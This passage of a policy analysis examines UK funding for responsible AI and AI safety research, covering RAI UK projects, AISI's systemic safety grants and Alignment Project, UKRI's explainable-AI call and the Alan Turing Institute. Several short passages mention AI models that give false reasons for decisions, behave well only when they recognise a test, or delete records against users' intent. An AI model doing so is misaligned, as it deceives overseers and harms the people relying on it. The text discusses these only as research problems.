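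RAI UK (2025) lists policy briefs and a checklist for police forces among the project's products. The achievements it reports are mostly evidence and briefings given to official bodies, including the Ministry of Justice and the College of Policing. A better test of the project's impact would be whether a force has dropped or changed a tool because of the checklist.

### PHAWM and audits by non-specialists

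Simone Stumpf's team at Glasgow wants people without technical training to be able to audit AI. The project, Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM), involves 31 researchers at seven universities and 28 outside partners, including Microsoft and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

PHAWM's software is supposed to help patients turn their concerns about a health tool into measures and test the tool against them. For example, a patient might ask whether the tool works for people who describe their symptoms in a second language, whereas a conventional audit might test how often the tool is right.

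The team developed its method with the people who might use it. In health, 17 patients, teachers and parents attended three-hour workshops on what information they needed and how they would measure harm. Another 96 cultural heritage workers took part in six workshops and two evaluation sessions. Both groups preferred the word "event" to "harm" because it also covers good outcomes. The finding is small but practical, because an auditor who records only harms cannot tell whether a system does more good than damage.

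PHAWM released a first version of its software and code by October 2025. The workshops helped the team design a tool that non-specialists can use, but this doesn't show that audits by non-specialists work. An experiment could test this by giving lay and professional auditors the same systems, with known faults, and counting the faults each group found. If lay auditors caught faults that professionals missed, the case for PHAWM would be much stronger. The team also hopes organisations will be able to use its audits as evidence that they comply with AI regulation, but a company might choose a panel likely to favour it.

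### AdSoLve and the limits of language models

Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London leads AdSoLve, which examines large language models in medicine and law. Liakata worries that institutions are adopting them too fast. Judges in the UK may already use them to summarise cases. A fluent summary can leave out the one fact that a case or diagnosis depends on, and general tests of language ability may not detect the omission. RAI UK's *AdSoLve* lists researchers from several disciplines on the team. They are building standard tests, called benchmarks, for these uses and criteria for judging whether a system is responsible.

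AdSoLve has the most striking figures of the three. RAI UK's 2025 report credits AdSoLve's toolkit with a 15% reduction in demographic bias in diagnostic tools at three NHS trusts and a 20% rise in clinicians' confidence in AI outputs.

Neither figure deserves much weight yet, because the report gives no baseline, sample size or comparison group. A 15% reduction would narrow a 10-percentage-point gap in misdiagnosis rates between patient groups to 8.5 points, but would hardly matter if the gap had been one point. Doctors' increased confidence is appropriate if the tool has become more accurate, but doctors who trust a poor tool more will make more mistakes.

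### Activity and changed practice

By August 2025 RAI UK's researchers had recorded 157 publications, 432 engagement activities, 36 influences on policy and £1.9 million of further funding in Researchfish, where grant holders report their own results. In the same annual report, RAI UK estimates that it has secured "at least £3 million" from other grants and activities. The larger figure probably includes money that researchers had not entered in Researchfish, but nobody can check this without a list of the grants. Either sum is small compared with £35 million, although public-interest research often attracts little outside money.

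Much of the policy work consists of answering consultations. RAI UK's *Reports* contains 15 responses, seven of them from PROBabLE Futures. Responding is worthwhile, but it should count as influencing policy only if the government acted on the response.

Some of the smaller projects offer better evidence. Andrew McStay's team at Bangor University helped complete a published technical standard for AI that is claimed to read or imitate human emotions. The Open University has adopted a teaching system that one project built. A team at Edinburgh had an AI handbook for teachers posted to every secondary school in Scotland. Other claimed benefits are not yet established. Five police forces were reviewing guidance on accountability, and a set of legal courses had over 56,000 page views, which may have come from far fewer learners.

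In September 2025 RAI UK also held the first UK AI Research Symposium at Northumbria University with two of EPSRC's hubs, AI for Collective Intelligence and the National Edge AI Hub. The event brought together 340 researchers and academics from 59 institutions, and about half of those attending were students or postdoctoral researchers. Several of RAI UK's early-career staff have since won permanent academic posts.

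### Did Parliament use the evidence?

RAI UK had an unusually good chance to influence policy when the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, opened an inquiry into AI in July 2025. Jorgensen, Paul and Oswald (2025) presented the keystone team's views in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to the Call for Evidence*. In its own submission, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, RAI UK urged caution about using AI to assess the age of young asylum seekers. Sarah Kiden, its human rights lead, appeared before the committee in October.

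The committee published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, calling for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The report's summary and introduction don't mention RAI UK or PROBabLE Futures, and neither does the committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Even a citation would show only that members had read the evidence. The summary raises the profiling of prisoners and face recognition in public places, both close to Oswald's work. But these concerns were already well known, and the committee received over 70 written submissions and held ten oral sessions, so the overlap doesn't establish that Oswald's work influenced the report.

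According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' uncorrected transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), Kiden told members that regulators lacked the skills to handle AI and would need training. Kiden also suggested that Britain might not have to rush and could learn by watching other countries, but the committee went further and wanted immediate legislation.

The committee had a closer personal link to RAI UK through its special adviser, Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham who had led an RAI UK project on building equality law into European technical standards. RAI UK may have helped develop expertise that the committee used. Yeung's influence can't simply be credited to the grant, however, because the committee could have wanted a leading specialist in AI and law anyway.

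The recommendations have not yet changed the law. The government had two months to reply, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without commitments. In the meantime, in July 2026, a new Prime Minister gave responsibility for AI to Kanishka Narayan, a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Narayan had already held the AI brief at DSIT, which the committee now refers to in the past tense, so the change of department is a weak excuse for delay.

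### Responsible AI beyond the specialist programmes

For responsible AI to become ordinary practice, researchers who use AI but don't develop it will have to adopt it too. In *Shaping responsible innovation through AI*, Chen, Acur and colleagues (2026) examined 3,287 AI-related social science projects funded by UKRI. Machine learning was the most common approach, and generative AI use was growing quickly. Concerns such as privacy, fairness and transparency were becoming more visible, but projects dealt with them unevenly.

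Some unevenness is reasonable. A historian using AI to read old shipping records has less reason to worry about privacy than a team predicting which families will need a social worker. The finding is worrying only if some projects with serious risks neglect them. Chen and colleagues want UKRI to check for responsible practice throughout a project's life, using six principles that include anticipating harm and involving the people affected.

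The study is only indirectly relevant to EPSRC. The research group that published it is funded by the Economic and Social Research Council, UKRI's council for social science, and the projects mostly apply AI to social questions. EPSRC's researchers are more likely to build the methods that others apply, which carries different risks. Social scientists can often name the people a project might harm, but someone designing a new training method may have no idea who will use it, so a form asking about affected groups would mostly produce guesses. EPSRC would need its own study, with questions about misuse and reliability that make sense before a method has any users.

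## How EPSRC's priorities relate to UK AI safety policy

AISI's staff test leading models, advise ministers and direct outside research on problems AISI chooses, while EPSRC relies mainly on peer review to choose which university research to fund. This split makes sense because ministers who need to know whether a new model could help someone attack a power station cannot wait 200 days for a grant decision, and AISI is poorly placed to judge which branch of mathematics AI will need in ten years. But research that is too slow for AISI and too specific for EPSRC may struggle to find a funder.

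The government announced the hubs on 6 February 2024, the same day it responded to its consultation on AI regulation. In that response, it left existing regulators to apply general principles in their own sectors and raised the possibility of binding rules for developers of the most capable models. Ministers presented the hubs mainly as a way to use AI in fields such as healthcare and chemistry. EPSRC had drawn up its shortlists by May 2023, about six months before the government founded the AI Safety Institute, so it could hardly have designed the hubs around the institute's work.

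DSIT oversaw both bodies until July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government decided to close the department (Times Higher Education, *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’*, 2026). AISI is still operating. In September, the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, would give up both full-time jobs, become AISI's vice-chair and advise a new AI Taskforce on security (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Lord Vallance, the former science minister, chairs the taskforce (Saran, *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair*, 2026).

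### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

EPSRC and AISI have worked together most visibly on the Systemic AI Safety Grants. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a guide for applicants written before the institute changed its name, distinguishes model safety, which means making the models themselves less dangerous, from systemic safety, which means protecting society and its infrastructure from the effects of using them. To take an invented example, if 20 banks used the same trading model, a simultaneous sell signal to all of them could crash the market even if the model had passed every test.

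The government announced the £8.5 million fund in May 2024 and opened a £4 million first phase that October. According to its launch notice, *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, AISI wanted to fund about 20 projects with up to £200,000 each. Universities, businesses and charities could apply, and up to 30% of a grant could go to partners abroad.

EPSRC and Innovate UK ran the assessment. The AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* gives the numbers at each stage:

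1. Over 300 teams applied.
2. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82.
3. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, assessed the 82.
4. AISI chose 20.

Fewer than 7% of applicants were successful. The guide had said that officials might use partial randomisation to draw up the shortlist, letting chance decide between some applications. This can be fair, because reviewers often can't tell which of two similar proposals is better.

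EPSRC normally funds proposals in the order a panel ranks them, but in the last step AISI could weigh the panel's recommendations against its own objectives. EPSRC supplied expertise and administration, while AISI set the programme's purpose and made the final selection. This seems sensible for a small policy fund, provided applicants understand that the highest-ranked proposal may not be funded.

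Two winners also direct EPSRC hubs. Michael Bronstein of the Erlangen AI Hub is working with researchers in Canada on trustworthy AI agents for checking information. Themis Prodromakis, who leads the APRIL microchip hub, has a project with Alexander Serb on AI guidance for investment strategies. Neither project obviously extends the hub's main research, so the overlap is better evidence about the people EPSRC funds than about the hubs' contribution to safety.

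Most of the 20 projects concern AI in a particular setting, such as hospitals, courts, telecoms or high-hazard industry. A few are closer to alignment. At Oxford, Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang are studying how AI should make hard choices, using the philosophical idea of parity. Someone choosing between a better-paid job and a more interesting one may find that neither seems better overall. If the jobs were exactly equal, an extra £10 of pay should make one the better choice, but for most people it wouldn't. The jobs are then on a par rather than equal. An AI system that reduces every option to a single score cannot represent this. If it scores the two jobs equally, an extra £10 will determine its choice, when it might do better to ask the person affected.

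The first projects were due to last 12 months. AISI's main tests of success were whether they identified promising subjects for larger grants and built a shared understanding of the field. Those are reasonable aims for exploratory work, but a project could achieve both without making any hospital or bank safer. The government promised the remaining £4.5 million for later phases, and AISI expected the first projects to guide its spending.

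### The Alignment Project

AISI took a more direct role in the Alignment Project, which it launched in summer 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries and planned a second round for summer 2026. The first grants probably averaged less than £450,000, since 60 grants of that size would have used £27 million and AISI needed money for the second round.

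The government lists UKRI among the backers but gives no sum for it and doesn't mention EPSRC. EPSRC's executive chair runs UKRI's AI programme, so EPSRC staff may well have been involved. But UKRI's backing could have been anything from help with running the competition to several million pounds, so the £27 million is not a measure of EPSRC or UKRI spending.

The AI Security Institute justifies the project by arguing that today's methods of training and controlling AI are "likely insufficient for the systems of tomorrow". It offers grants of up to £1 million, and sometimes more. Two of its advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, particularly want research that could provide mathematical guarantees.

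The limits of testing explain why. Suppose a developer tries 10,000 requests on a model and gets no harmful answers. A standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence, at about

3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%

At a million requests a day, that would still allow 300 harmful answers. The rule also holds only if real requests resemble the test requests, and an attacker will deliberately send ones that don't. A proof would cover every request that met its assumptions, although proving anything so general about a large language model is very hard.

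EPSRC's ordinary funding could matter most in alignment research. AISI says alignment needs ideas from fields including learning theory and information theory. The INFORMED-AI hub already works on information theory, and mathematicians at the ProbAI hub study how to make uncertain predictions rigorous. Both hubs could produce work that alignment researchers can use without calling themselves alignment centres. The risk is that nobody connects this work to alignment, because a mathematician with a five-year hub grant has little need to look for problems at AISI.

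### What UKRI's AI strategy promises

UKRI's AI strategy, published in February 2026, has six priorities: developing AI technology, using AI in research, training people, helping organisations adopt AI, making AI responsible and trustworthy, and building data and computing infrastructure. UKRI does not break down its targeted AI budget of about £1.6 billion by priority.

Safety appears mainly under the fifth priority. By 2031, UKRI wants regulated sectors to be using AI systems shown to be safe, fair and accountable. It promises to fund technical research on assurance (gathering evidence that a system meets stated requirements), safety, explainability and bias. UKRI will also give the projects it funds tools and training for responsible AI, and make these compulsory "where appropriate".

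The strategy mentions alignment once, in the foreword, where EPSRC's Charlotte Deane lists it with environmental impact, malicious use and regulation as issues UKRI must take into account. None of the six priorities contains a commitment to alignment research, and the strategy doesn't mention AISI. Elsewhere, UKRI commits to making Britain a leader in agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It would be odd to fund more independent agents without also funding research on whether they do what people intend.

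The omission may matter less than it seems, because research on explainability can contribute to alignment without being labelled as such, and UKRI promised a delivery plan that could add detail. But funders use strategies to tell researchers what to prepare for, and someone deciding whether to build a university group on alignment would find little encouragement in this one.

### From priority to grant: explainable AI

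In the first competition under its new AI programme, UKRI invited speculative research on explainable AI, with a deadline of 20 October 2026. It will pay up to £482,000 per project, so its budget of up to £10 million could fund 20 projects of the maximum size.

Explainable AI fits two of the strategy's priorities. UKRI wants Britain to lead in the technology, and it also wants explainability to support safety and trust. The call reflects both aims. Applicants could study topics including the reasoning steps a model writes out before answering and mechanistic interpretability, which examines how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour.

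A model's own explanation isn't enough to establish why it made a decision. If a bank's AI rejects a loan and gives low income as the reason, researchers can test this by changing one detail of the application at a time. If raising the applicant's income makes no difference but changing the postcode wins approval, the stated reason was false. Alignment researchers face a harder version of this problem, because a model might behave well only because it recognises a test. No question put to it during the test would then reveal how it behaves elsewhere, but examining its internal workings might.

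UKRI asked applicants to explain how success could serve the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and Industrial Strategy, both aimed largely at growth, but did not ask them to show that their ideas would make advanced models safer. It also ruled out projects that are mostly social science, law, policy or ethics. It could therefore fund a proposal to detect deception in AI agents or one to make a factory's quality-control system easier to understand, and the balance between such projects will depend largely on the reviewers' preferences.

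Those reviewers are the applicants. Each team reviews about eight rival proposals, and each proposal receives up to eight reviews. UKRI then ranks the proposals without convening a panel or letting applicants reply. It normally disqualifies teams that fail to return their reviews on time. To stop applicants from marking down rivals to improve their own chances, UKRI separates reviewers into pools and uses an algorithm to allocate the proposals. It can also depart from the ranking to get a better balance of projects.

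This process is fast, with projects due to start on 1 February 2027, 104 days after the deadline. It also suits risky ideas in one respect, because UKRI has said that projects may fail and need not produce a working model. But a panel can spot a flaw that individual reviewers missed, and an applicant's reply can correct a reviewer's misunderstanding. Both probably matter more for unusual proposals. UKRI plans to evaluate the process and should check whether reviewers rewarded risk.

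### The Alan Turing Institute and national resilience

Ministers have intervened much more directly at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science. EPSRC provides its core funding, which pays for running costs such as rent, management and IT. In EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), an independent panel praised the research but criticised the institute's governance and financial oversight. The panel recommended at least £15 million a year, provided the institute reformed its governance and produced clear plans for its strategy, business and finances. The government then announced £100 million over five years, or £20 million a year.

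The panel also found no agreement on how the institute related to other bodies, including AISI and RAI UK. Some researchers saw the institute as a competitor. Others thought a single university could have done its work, although the panel heard the opposite view too.

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the Alan Turing Institute's board telling it to concentrate on national security, defence and sovereign capability, meaning technology Britain controls itself. Vallance defended the letter in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), saying the institute had to move away from "a broad portfolio of projects". Staff alleged that Kyle had threatened its funding. Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported that the institute's leaders agreed to do more defence work but said they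 would continue with health and the environment where this served the government's missions or their other funders.

One employee told Packer, in *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, that a single focus was "too narrow" because AI is useful in so many areas. DSIT replied that the institute depended heavily on public money, so the government was entitled to some say. Both points are fair. The Haldane principle protects decisions on individual research proposals, but a minister who can redirect a whole institute has less need to interfere with them.

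A second review, covered in April by UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed 'unsatisfactory' in review* (2026), gave the government more leverage over the institute. According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the panel again found excellent science but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The panel wanted external scientific scrutiny, a value-for-money framework agreed with EPSRC, and a single mission built around national resilience, security and defence. UKRI told the institute to produce a plan by September for independent assessors to examine.

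The Alan Turing Institute has adopted the new mission, but the change is not complete. *Chief Technology Officer*, a September job advertisement, describes the institute's purpose as securing "the UK’s national resilience for the age of AI". Another post in its *Vacancy Search Results*, dated 23 October, is for a scientist to work on sovereign language models and still names environment and sustainability among the institute's mission areas.

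*Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported on 30 November that a midterm review had found "positive progress" and that the institute was on the right trajectory. This was probably the independent assessment UKRI had promised. If so, the plan has passed its first test, although making progress towards value for money is a lower standard than achieving it.

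George Williamson, the new chief executive, wants the institute to protect critical systems and detect disinformation spread by hostile states. These aims are close to AISI's idea of systemic safety, and three of the institute's researchers already hold an AISI grant to study disinformation during security incidents. The overlap makes the longstanding question of how the institute and AISI should divide their work more pressing.

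### Present harms or the most capable models?

Williamson also takes a side in a wider disagreement about which risks deserve public money. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Guardian interview in which Williamson reported seeing no convincing evidence for the probabilities that some people in the industry assign to human extinction. Williamson was more immediately worried about dependence on foreign AI, after the United States temporarily blocked access to Anthropic's best models in June. RAI UK's keystone teams also concentrate on near-term harms, such as a wrong police match or a missed diagnosis.

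Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and advises the Alignment Project, calls the risk from advanced AI "one of the most important technological problems of our time". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who also advises the project, considers research on controlling advanced AI a crucial investment. AISI says small experiments have already shown signs of AI acting unpredictably or undermining its intended goals.

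Williamson's doubt about the percentages is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on alignment. An AI agent that deletes a hospital's records while trying to tidy them has failed to do what its users intended, and that is worth preventing whatever the risk of extinction. A different objection to publicly funding alignment research is that AI companies have money and a commercial reason to make their models obedient, whereas prisoners wrongly scored as dangerous have no such backer. Public funders should therefore look for alignment problems that companies neglect, such as how to prevent harm to people who are not their customers, or how to let outsiders check a company's claims.

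Ministers usually avoid the choice by saying that safety research builds trust and so speeds up adoption. Kyle used this argument for the systemic grants, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, used it for the Alignment Project. The argument is a poor guide to what to fund because safety research can succeed and still reduce adoption, for example when researchers discover that hospitals should stop using a tool.

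The headline sums don't show which side is winning. The Alignment Project's £27 million includes company, charitable and foreign money, while RAI UK's £35 million is public money that also pays for staff and events. Comparing public spending on research projects, by year, gives a better idea:

| Competition | Public money for projects | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAI UK keystone projects | £10.5m | Up to 47 months | About £2.7m |
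| Systemic AI Safety Grants, first phase | Up to £4m | 12 months | Up to £4m |
| Explainable AI call | Up to £10m | Up to 24 months | About £5m |
| Alignment Project | No separate public figure | – | – |

On this basis, responsible AI does not dominate, although its projects last much longer. The table also leaves out RAI UK's smaller grants and AISI's own testing and research, so it cannot show whether Britain spends too little on the most capable models.

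The length of grants may matter as much as total funding. A doctoral student needs three or four years of support, but a systemic grant lasts 12 months and an explainability project lasts two years. UKRI also does not allow the explainability grants or the hubs' grants to pay for PhD students. AISI can commission alignment research quickly, but it will keep competing for the same few specialists unless someone trains more. EPSRC already runs doctoral centres and fellowships, so it could train them without taking over AISI's work or choosing between present and future harms.
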